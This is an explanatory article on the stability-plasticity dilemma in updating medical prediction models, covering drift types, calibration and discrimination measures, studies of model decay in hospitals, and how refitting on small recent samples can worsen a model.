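# The Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Updating Medical AI Models

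## Why medical models need updating, and what stability and plasticity mean

The stability-plasticity dilemma is the problem of building a system that can learn new things without losing what it already does well. Researchers first described it for brains and artificial neural networks. It has since become a practical problem in medicine, where hospitals use AI models built from the records of past patients. Patients, tests and treatments change, so the people who maintain a model have to update it, and an update can make predictions worse where they used to be good. Many products face this problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems degrade and how to correct them, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025.

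### A model that predicts death in hospital

Take a model that estimates, on admission, the risk that a patient will die during the hospital stay. Its inputs, or features, are facts from the record such as age, diagnoses and blood tests. Its output is a probability. Logistic regression, the simplest common kind of model, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An invented version with only two features might read:

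log odds of death = −6 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A 70-year-old with a lactate of 2 has log odds of −2.2, or a risk of dying of about 10%. With a lactate of 4, the same patient's risk is 23%.

The three numbers in the formula are its parameters, and developers pick the values that best fit data from past patients. A neural network may have millions of parameters, also fitted to past data. In a locked model, the parameters stay fixed after the model goes into use, even if the hospital changes.

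### Three kinds of drift

X stands for a patient's features and Y for the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Drift is a change in the probabilities of X and Y, or in the link between them, from an earlier period (period 1) to a later one (period 2). *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator and sorts drift by what has changed.

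Covariate drift is a change in the inputs: P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X). Suppose the hospital opens a geriatric ward and its average patient gets older. If age affects the risk of death as it did before, the formula is still right for each patient. But the workload can still change. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that more patients may now cross the risk threshold for treatment, even though the model ranks them correctly. Changes in measurement are more troublesome. They cite an AI breast-screening system that called back three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although the AI itself had not changed.

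Target drift is a change in how often the outcome occurs (P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y)). For example, an epidemic might raise deaths from 10% to 20% of admissions. Guan and colleagues call this label shift, and their stricter definition also requires the mix of features to stay the same among patients who die and among those who survive. Under that condition, Bayes' rule gives each patient's new risk. The overall odds of death rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A 10% risk becomes 20% and a 50% risk becomes 69%, but the ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

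Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs X and the outcome Y: P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X). If a new treatment makes high lactate less deadly, the true weight on lactate might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 then has a real risk of 12%, but the old formula still gives 23%. Revising the definition of a disease similarly makes a model that predicts the diagnosis less accurate.

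These kinds of drift can occur together. The epidemic above also changed P(Y | X), since patients with identical features became more likely to die. Rotalinti and colleagues give COVID-19 vaccination as a real example of mixed drift because it made the disease rarer and also changed how often infection led to death. They consider it an open problem to determine how much each kind of drift has contributed to a model's decline.

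### Measuring how good the predictions are

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). When the outcome is death, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here are five invented patients and two versions of a model, the second of which doubles every risk predicted by the first.

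| Patient | Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Survived | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | Died | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | Survived | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | Survived | 5% | 10% |

There are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor. Patient 1 outranks all three survivors and patient 3 outranks two of them, so both versions have an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83.

Drift can greatly reduce a model's discrimination. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care data from 2008 to 2010. Its AUROC was 0.73 at first and below 0.60 by the end of 2015. The article attributes the decline to changed inputs, especially the hospital's switch in 2015 to ICD-10, a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. The switch may not fully explain the decline, since the first signs of trouble appeared only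 "a few years" after training, possibly before the switch. How drift is classified depends on the model. The codes were inputs here, but Rotalinti and colleagues list the same change of codes under concept drift, because in other models the codes define the disease to be predicted.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. Two of the five patients (40%) died. Version A predicted an average risk of 16% and version B predicted 32%, so both were too low, especially A. *Calibration* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2019) describes two numbers that summarize such errors by comparing predicted log odds with outcomes. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk overall. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and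 too low for low-risk ones.

One of their examples is a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries, developed on patients from 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. The slope alone would mean that about 80% of patients given a 90% risk had blocked arteries, as did about 20% of those given a 10% risk. The intercept alone would cut the odds to roughly a third of those predicted, so about 26% of patients given a 50% risk would have blocked arteries.

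Errors like these change who gets treated. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of cardiovascular risk that had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776) when tested on two million people. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk of death and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Version A scores 0.243 and version B scores 0.172. Predicting 40% for all five patients would score 0.240, so version A does slightly worse than a constant guess despite its good ranking. The score also depends on the death rate. Where 10% of patients die, predicting 10% for everyone scores 0.09, so a Brier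 score that improves over the years may only mean that fewer patients are dying.

### What an update can change

Updates differ in how much of the model they touch:

- Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks with one or two new parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone.
- Partial fine-tuning trains some of a neural network's parameters further on new data and freezes the others.
- Refitting, which machine-learning researchers usually call full retraining, estimates all the parameters again from chosen data.
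- Redevelopment reopens the design itself, with new features or a different type of model.

Recalibration would be enough for the epidemic described above, where everyone's odds rose by the same factor, but it could not correct the weight on lactate. The larger updates can correct it, but they also risk distorting every other weight that was still right.

### From neural networks to hospital models

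That tension is much older than medical AI. The neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg named it the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, restated it by asking how a brain achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". Adults reach for objects steadily, yet they adapt fast when an experimenter fits them with prisms that invert the view. Stability in this sense meant resisting only those fluctuations that make no difference to success, so it does not contradict plasticity. However, a single cell, working from its own signals, cannot distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't.

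In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) proposed a network design as a solution. One part compares each input with its stored categories and refines a category when the match is close. When the match is poor, a second part interrupts the first and starts a search, which can create a new category. A setting called vigilance determines how close a match must be. The network therefore stores unfamiliar material separately instead of overwriting existing categories.

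Ordinary neural networks have no such arrangement. French (1999) explained in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that these networks store everything in a single set of shared weights. The sharing lets a network generalize, but it also exposes the network to catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new data. French called this a radical form of the stability-plasticity problem.

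Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, observed that researchers had studied too much plasticity and too much stability separately, and argued that the two are ends of one continuum. The failure at the stable end is entrenchment, in which whatever a network learned first is hard to correct. The cause they discuss is that the standard training method for the networks they describe corrects each weight in proportion to the error times s(1 − s), where s is a unit's output between 0 and 1. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but about 0.01 at s = 0.99, so a unit that has settled near 0 or 1 hardly changes even when it is wrong. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the factor keeps the unit correctable.

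In their own simulations of word learning, the advantage of early words appeared only without the constant. An earlier study by other researchers had found the advantage even with the constant in place, so the constant alone does not determine whether the advantage appears. The newer simulations also showed much less catastrophic forgetting after a period of entrenchment, which fits the idea of a continuum.

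Guan and colleagues, citing Mermillod's article, applied the idea to deployed medical models. For them, stability means preserving prior knowledge, and plasticity means adapting to new medical knowledge, disease rates and guidelines. They warn, "Excessive retraining can destabilize models, while infrequent updates lead to performance decay." The warning appears in a list of open challenges, and they don't quantify "excessive" or "infrequent". The works they cite for the danger of frequent updates concern forgetting in neural networks, whereas many clinical models are regressions like the one above. Studies of updated models are needed to show whether both dangers are real for a given model and how much updating would avoid both.

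### Retention and consistency

Guan and colleagues describe stability as keeping a model's learned decision boundaries so that clinicians get consistent support. This description conflates two properties, retention and consistency. Retention means the updated model still performs well on the kinds of patients the earlier version handled well. Consistency means it gives the same patient the same prediction as before, unless there is a reason to change it.

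An updated model can perform as well as the old version and still be inconsistent with it. Suppose each version sorts 1,000 patients into high and low risk and gets 900 right. Accuracy stays at 90%, so an accuracy audit would show no loss. But if the two versions make their 100 errors on entirely different patients, 200 patients change category with no change in their data, and each of these changes is called a prediction flip.

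An update might change the category of only 10 patients in 1,000, which looks very consistent. But if those 10 are all the patients with a rare disease, and the old version classified them correctly, the new version misses every case of that disease.

A count of changed answers is a poor measure of retention. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, answered the same radiology exam questions again after several months and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That would matter to a clinician who had relied on the first answers, but the figure alone does not show whether GPT-4 got worse, because some of the new answers may have replaced wrong ones.

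Retention is not always desirable. In *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg (2013) argues that the settings that controlled an infant's arm should not go on to control an adult's, and calls forgetting "a good property" in this case. *The Stability Plasticity Dilemma*, a set of talk notes from Middlesex University, distinguishes a simple version of the problem, keeping old memories while learning new ones, from a harder version in which the system must also lose the memories that people lose. Carpenter and Grossberg's design only partially solves the harder version because it does not allow forgetting.

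The kind of drift largely determines which old knowledge the hospital model should keep. Under pure covariate drift, the relation it learned between patient features and outcomes still holds. If fewer young patients arrive this year, the model will need what it learned about them when they return. Under concept drift, part of that relation is no longer true. For example, a mortality model trained on COVID-19 patients in 2020 learned a link between infection and death that vaccination has since changed, and an update should remove it. This makes retention harder to test. If developers test an updated model against the recorded outcomes of its 2020 patients, it will score worse than a version that never learned about vaccination, because it correctly dropped the old link.

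## What happens when a model is never or rarely updated

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) shows how models decay when they are not updated. The researchers used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, and the others included a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers then left all seven unchanged and tested them on the next nine years of admissions.

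Seven models for predicting kidney injury continued to rank patients by risk about equally well over time, with an AUROC that stayed at roughly 0.75, according to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. But all seven came to overestimate the risk. Over the same years, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and Davis and colleagues found that changes in this rate were strongly linked to the growing overprediction.

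The odds of kidney injury fell from 0.083 to 0.066, a factor of 0.79. If that factor applied to every patient, a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of 16.5%, and a predicted risk of 10% to a true risk of 8.1%. The ranking of patients by risk would not change, as in the epidemic example.

Veterans admitted in the later years were older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. These changes would normally raise the rate of kidney injury, but the rate fell. This suggests that patients with similar features had become less likely to develop kidney injury, which is concept drift.

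The regressions' overprediction kept growing, while that of the random forest and the neural network stayed small. The gap widened as the links between features and kidney injury changed. A likely reason is that a simple regression gives each feature one weight for all patients, and a weight that is right on average can be wrong for a group that becomes more common. A forest or a network can learn separate patterns for separate groups. However, Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also tested models of death within 30 days of admission, and there a regression with an L2 penalty, which holds the weights closer to zero during fitting, drifted about as little as the random forest.

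### Who gets treated when the risks are wrong

Overprediction matters when doctors act at a fixed level of risk. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of offering a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. Suppose a model used for this decision was once well calibrated, but the men now coming to the clinic have half the odds of cancer that it predicts. Here are 1,000 invented patients.

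| Men | Predicted risk | Real risk | Cancers | Biopsy at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 5% | 2.6% | 14 | No |
| 250 | 15% | 8.1% | 20 | Yes |
| 200 | 40% | 25% | 50 | Yes |

The doctors biopsy 450 men. If they applied their own rule to correct risks, they would biopsy 200 and spare the 250 men in the middle row the procedure.

The extra biopsies find 20 more cancers, but they are still a net loss if doctors biopsy at a 10% risk threshold. Choosing that threshold means accepting nine biopsies of men without cancer for each cancer found. Net benefit is therefore the number of cancers found minus one-ninth of the number of biopsies that found none. Per 1,000 men, this is 70 − 380/9, or about 28, for the outdated model and 50 − 150/9, or about 33, for a corrected one. The drift lowers net benefit by the equivalent of more than five detected cancers per 1,000 men, although both versions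 have the same AUROC. At a 20% threshold, both would select the same 200 men, so the drift would not change net benefit.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk between 2001 and 2011. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland over that period. At the start, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Better anaesthesia and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

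### Other models, other rates of decay

Discrimination sometimes worsens before calibration does. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, trained five models on 157,196 UK heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The neural network's AUROC started at 0.83 and, on the fitted trend, fell by about 0.04 over those 27 months. Logistic regression's AUROC fell by about 0.025 and the random forest's by about 0.01. Calibration barely changed. The neural network's average gap between predicted and observed risk grew by about 0.14 percentage points, and logistic regression showed no significant change.

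This nearly reverses the order in the veterans' hospitals, where the neural network lasted well and the regressions did not. The two studies differ in outcome, country and length, so we can't tell which difference was responsible, but together they show that the type of model is a poor guide to how long it will last. Small gaps between the British models may also be due to chance. Dong and colleagues report very narrow confidence intervals for their overall score, but these intervals describe the average of 1,000 resamples of the same patients, so drawing more resamples would narrow them without adding any patients.

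Some of the British decline came in steps. Performance dropped between October and December 2017 and again in June and July 2018, when the mix of planned, urgent and emergency operations shifted sharply. A straight trend line through the whole period does not show these drops.

Young and Steele, whose work Guan and colleagues summarize, used 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018 to track four models that predict, at emergency admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Ten-fold cross-validation had been a poor guide to their performance over time. It splits one dataset into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine, so it never tests a model on patients from a later period than those in its training data.

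According to Guan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed that decision-support systems trained on older hospital records predicted less accurately than systems trained on recent ones, because clinical practice had changed in between. What doctors order or prescribe can change within weeks of a new guideline, whereas age will probably predict death next year much as it does now.

Broader claims about how fast models decay have weaker evidence behind them. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied AI "aging", their term for the loss of quality as time passes since a model was last trained. They tested four standard types of model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, cite this work as one of two sources for their claim that most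 clinical AI models become substantially less effective within years of deployment. But Vela's only healthcare data concerned operations, so the study can't establish how common decay is among models that predict patients' outcomes.

### Systems in routine use

Most of these studies ran old records through models that no clinician was using. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, instead followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the systems' parameters or thresholds. The table gives each system's results at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

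| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the AUROC barely changed in the first six months, but the calibration slope had already dropped well below 1, meaning the predictions were too extreme. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. System D lost more discrimination than A and B but less calibration.

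Kopanitsa then compared possible causes and found that the falling slope was only weakly associated with changes in patients' demographics, but much more strongly associated with missing inputs. In systems A and B, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly absent when the model made its prediction, because of changes in when staff recorded them or when results arrived. The patients themselves may have changed little. These are associations in four anonymous systems, and outsiders can't check what happened on the wards, but they point to a cause that a hospital would miss if it looked only for changes in its patients.

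### Slow decay and sudden breaks

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports that the rate of alerts had more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic, forcing the shutdown. Severe COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis, so a surge of these patients could easily trigger alerts from a model built before the disease existed.

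Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have long relied on users' complaints to find failing models. Complaints can reveal a sudden failure, such as a doubling of alerts, though usually after it has done some harm. They are badly suited to finding the slow overprediction in the veterans' kidney models, because no one on a ward notices that a predicted risk of 10% should now be 8%.

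The remedies differ too. Hospitals know about some sudden changes in advance, such as a new edition of the diagnosis codes or a software update, and staff can translate the new codes into the old ones before the switch. Hospitals get no such notice of a pandemic. As Davis and colleagues point out, a team can't correct some shifts until it has collected enough data from the new conditions. In the first weeks of a new disease, switching the model off may be the only quick remedy.

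A sudden drop in performance can also have a simpler cause than a broken model. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a VA score that ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The score comes from a logistic regression trained on 2016 data. The researchers applied its original weights to the veterans' records each December from 2016 to 2020. For the first three Decembers, about 18% of the veterans in the top tenth of scores were hospitalized or died, with no significant drift. The figure was 15.7% after December 2019 and 14.3% a year later. The last year had an estimated 18,288 more false positives than 2016, while the AUROC stayed stable.

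Almost all of this decline follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The share of all veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the 2016 figure of 18.3% had fallen in the same proportion, it would have reached 14.5%, close to the 14.3% observed. In both years, the top tenth also contained about 48% of the veterans who were hospitalized or died, so the score identified them about as well as before.

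Kolla and colleagues link the drop to the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. The larger decline came in the 90 days after the December 2019 scores, most of which passed before COVID-19 had much effect on American hospitals.

### When leaving a model alone does little harm

The obvious updates to the VA score would have achieved little. Recalibrating it to lower everyone's predicted risk would leave the same veterans in the top tenth. Kolla and colleagues also refitted the model to the 2016 records without the features that had shifted most or had the greatest influence, but this did not reduce the drift. The locked version was no worse than these alternatives. The VA could reduce false positives by flagging fewer veterans.

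Other models have held up through the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested six neural networks at two German hospitals, each of which had one network for delirium, one for sepsis and one for acute kidney injury. The training records ended in 2017 at one hospital and 2018 at the other, and the tests ran to 2021. The AUROC did not differ significantly between years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but net benefit at the thresholds of interest did not change significantly, and alerts did not surge. This can happen because, as the biopsy example shows, a wrong risk estimate does no harm if it leaves the patient on the same side of the threshold.

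The study's results call for caution because its corresponding author works for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company, and because only about 2% of patients had sepsis, so the statistical test could have missed a modest loss of net benefit. The kidney injury result is still a useful contrast with the veterans' hospitals, where calibration for the same condition drifted over nine years. In Germany, calibration showed no shift over three or four years.

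An apparent error may even be a sign of success, when clinicians act on a high predicted risk and prevent the outcome.

### How long a model can be left alone

No single update interval suits every model. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models that predicted outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023, using a monitoring system that recalibrated a model whenever its calibration drifted too far. The mortality model needed two recalibrations in ten years, in 2014 and 2018, while the pneumonia model needed four and the readmission model six. Annual updates would have been far too frequent for the mortality model but too late for the readmission model in 2014 and 2020, when it needed two updates within the year. Davis and colleagues similarly concluded in 2017 that updates should respond to periods of rapid drift and not only follow a fixed schedule.

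How long a model lasts depends mainly on how fast the outcome's rate and its relationship to the features change. Readmission depends partly on hospital policy and the supply of beds, which may be why the readmission model needed the most attention. Inputs also matter, since a model that relies on age and long-standing diagnoses is less exposed to changes in workflow than one that needs a blood result from the past hour.

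How much drift is tolerable depends on how the prediction is used. A clinic that treats everyone above a 10% risk needs accurate probabilities, especially near 10%. A programme that calls the 500 patients at highest risk needs only a good ranking, and in most of these studies the ranking stayed good for longer than the probabilities stayed accurate.

Developers can also try to build a model that needs fewer updates. Xiong and colleagues fit a separate model to each past period and one to the current period. They then consider weighted mixtures of these models, discard any that predict current patients poorly, and treat the rest as possible futures. The final model is the one whose worst performance across those futures is best. They report that it was more stable than competing methods on records of suicide risk from 2005 to 2021, a period that included both a change of diagnosis codes and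 the pandemic. Every possible future is a blend of the past and the present, so the method may not protect against a disease or treatment that changes the outcome in an entirely new way.

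## Why frequent refitting on recent patients can make a model worse

Refitting a model often on only the newest patients, in order to counter decay, can make it worse because there are few such patients. Small groups can differ from one another by chance alone, which statisticians call sampling noise. Refitting adjusts the model to this noise as well as to real drift, without distinguishing between them.

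### What a model learns from a small sample

Suppose that 10 of a hospital's patients this quarter share a rare feature and that each has a 20% risk of death. On average, two of them will die. But there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none will, and a 12% chance that four or more will. So almost one refit in four would produce a model that treats the feature as harmless, or as at least twice as dangerous as it is.

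The case with no deaths is especially bad for logistic regression, which is fitted by choosing the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If everyone with the feature survived, lowering its weight always improves the fit slightly, so the weight falls towards minus infinity until the software stops. The model then gives the next patient with the feature a risk near zero, however ill that patient is. With 80 such patients, there would practically always be at least one death, and the death rate would usually be between 11% and 29%.

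Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured how much sampling noise can change one patient's prediction. They fitted a logistic regression with eight features to 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They fitted the same kind of model to a random 500 of these patients, of whom 35 died. To imitate other samples of the same size, they repeatedly redrew patients at random from each dataset, allowing repeats, and fitted a new model each time. For a patient with a 20% risk under the original large-sample model, the models fitted to redrawn data predicted risks of about 15% to 25%. With 500 patients, the range was about 0% to 80%.

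All the patients came from the same population, so nothing had drifted. The models also had a penalty on large weights, which is supposed to reduce the effect of noise. The AUROC did not reveal the problem, since it was 0.82 for the small-sample model and 0.80 for the large-sample model.

### Refitting a lung transplant model every quarter

American hospitals allocate donor lungs partly by a score that predicts survival in the year after a transplant. The score dates from 2005 and had been updated only twice by 2015. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested the effect of more frequent updates. They built a logistic regression to predict death within a year from the score's features, such as age, diagnosis, kidney function and the distance a patient can walk in six minutes. Their starting data covered 2,853 adults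 who received lungs between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year.

The researchers then worked through the 24 quarters from 2010 to 2015. They tested the model on one quarter's patients, updated it with those patients, and tested the new version on the next quarter's. On average, a quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths. Mortality over the six years was 13.2%, well below the starting level.

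The study compared five strategies. The first never updated the model. The second recalibrated the intercept, which shifts every patient's log odds by the same amount. The third recalibrated both the intercept and the slope, which also stretches or compresses the differences between patients' log odds. The fourth refitted all 15 parameters. The fifth used a statistical test at each update to choose among these options. The results below are for updates that used only the latest quarter's data.

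| Strategy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Let a test choose | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 |
| Refit everything | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

Refitting did worst, with a slope of 0.021. Two patients whose predicted log odds differed by 2 had real log odds that differed by only about 0.04 on average. The ranking was less damaged, which suggests that some extreme predictions pulled the slope down. Runaway weights like the one described above would produce such predictions. One of the model's features was a rise in creatinine (a marker of kidney trouble) of 150% or more, but in seven of the 24 quarters no patient had such a rise, so there was no data to estimate its weight. Sixty deaths for 15 parameters is four per parameter,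 about the same ratio as in Riley's small sample.

The model that was never updated and the refitted models tied on the Brier score. The old model overestimated risk because mortality had fallen, while the refitted models used current data but had too little of it. Predicting 13.2% for every patient would have scored 0.115, better than either, although nobody could have known that figure in advance. Even the recalibrated models beat that score by only 0.002, because these features are poor predictors of which lung patients are at higher risk.

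### Why the study also favours frequent updates

Schnellinger and colleagues conclude in their abstract that more frequent updating gave better results "regardless of update strategy". That seems to contradict the table because they varied the updates in two ways. In one analysis, they waited one, two, four or eight quarters between updates and used all the new patients from that period. In the other, they updated every quarter but added older patients to the new ones. These are the calibration slopes for refitting.

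| Data in each refit | Refit every quarter | Refit only after that much new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 quarters | 0.362 | 0.180 |
| 4 quarters | 0.532 | 0.499 |
| 8 quarters | 0.761 | 0.570 |

Less frequent refitting looks better in the right-hand column, but each step down also doubles the amount of data. With the same amount of data, refitting every quarter gives the better slope. So the abstract's conclusion holds for refitting only if the window stays the same length. The comparison is slightly uneven because a team that waits eight quarters uses the original model for the first two years.

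The abstract also reports that all the updating methods meaningfully improved the Brier score, but the improvement from quarterly refits on one quarter of data was not statistically significant.

The refits on eight quarters used about 483 deaths, close to the 508 used to fit the original model, and had nearly the same AUROC (0.602 against 0.603) and slope. They were therefore about as noisy as the original, but they reflected current mortality, and their Brier score improved to 0.113, the same score that recalibrating the intercept on a single quarter had achieved.

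### How many patients a refit needs

Learning the accidents of a sample is called overfitting, and it pushes the calibration slope in new patients below 1. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, give a formula that links the expected slope S to the number of patients N:

N = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

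P is the number of weights, and R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the features explain. For the lung model, an AUROC of 0.60 and a death rate of 13% imply an R² of about 0.015, if patients' log odds follow a bell curve. With eight quarters of data, the expected slope is then roughly 0.8, close to the observed 0.761. With one quarter, it is roughly 0.3, far above the observed 0.021. The formula describes ordinary overfitting, so this gap again points to runaway weights.

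Reaching a calibration slope of 0.9, the usual target, would require data from about 9,000 patients, or five years of American lung transplants. A model with strongly predictive features would need far fewer patients.

A sample size that is adequate on average may still produce a poorly calibrated model in any one refit. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, show that the calibration slope can vary widely between samples of the recommended size. They propose choosing a size that gives, for example, an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. A team developing one model might accept those odds, but a team that refits 24 times should expect about five versions to fall outside that range.

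Penalties that shrink the weights help, but they can't fully replace data. In simulations by Martin and colleagues, these penalties reduced overfitting on average but made performance vary more from one sample to the next. Earlier studies cited in their paper found that the estimated penalty tended to be too weak in the samples where shrinkage was most needed.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The lung study also gave its updates an advantage that no hospital could have had. It updated the model with patients from the first quarter of 2010 and tested it on patients from the second. But doctors would not know who in the first group had survived a full year until the end of March 2011, so a hospital could not have used the updated model until the second quarter of 2011, a year later than in the study.

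Schnellinger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "inherently retrospective" and call for prospective tests with varying delays between prediction and outcome. They don't estimate how much the delay would reduce performance. It would affect every strategy that updates, so it may not change their ranking, but leaving it out makes the gains over never updating look more immediate than they could be in practice.

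### The best window in a simple model

A longer window reduces noise but includes patients from a time when the relationship between features and outcomes was different. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose the true weight of one feature follows a random walk, changing each period by a random step with mean zero and variance q. A refit on one period's patients estimates the weight with variance v. The team averages the estimates from the last w periods, which is roughly equivalent to refitting on all those patients together.

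Averaging w independent estimates cuts the noise to v/w. The average also lags behind the current weight. The latest step is missing from all but the newest of the w estimates, so it contributes an error of (w − 1)/w times its size. The step before that contributes (w − 2)/w times its size, and so on. Squaring these fractions, adding them up and multiplying by q gives the second term of the expected squared error:

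error = v/w + q(w − 1)(2w − 1)/(6w)

For long windows, the second term is close to qw/3. The sum of v/w and qw/3 is smallest when v/w² = q/3, so the best window is near w = √(3v/q). With invented values of v = 0.04 and q = 0.0012, the best window is about 10 periods.

| Window (periods) | Noise | Lag | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
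| 20 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Suppose the true weight were 0.5, as it is for lactate in the invented formula for death in hospital. The typical error would be 0.20 with one period of data, 0.09 with ten and 0.13 with forty. A window somewhat longer or shorter than the best one adds little error, but using only the latest period is worse than using far too many periods.

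The best window also depends on the hospital's size. A hospital with four times as many patients has a v of 0.01, so its best window is five periods, and its error falls to 0.0034. A smaller hospital needs a longer window and still ends up with a less accurate weight.

This illustration leaves out a good deal. It treats one weight at a time, whereas a real model has many weights that drift at different speeds. It also assumes that outcomes are known immediately. Each period of delay adds q to the error, so if the periods are quarters, a one-year delay adds 0.0048 regardless of the window's length.

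The best window also depends on how the truth drifts. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, derive the same lag of about qw/3 for models that learn a sequence of tasks. They prove that a limited window is best when the truth follows a random walk, while all past data help when it only varies around a fixed centre. When it moves steadily in one direction, they find that the newest task alone is best. This last result doesn't carry over to a small hospital, because they weigh the lag against the resources retraining takes, while a small hospital has to weigh it against the noise from having few patients. If the weight in the example rose by 0.035 every period, about the size of a typical random step, the best window would be four periods.

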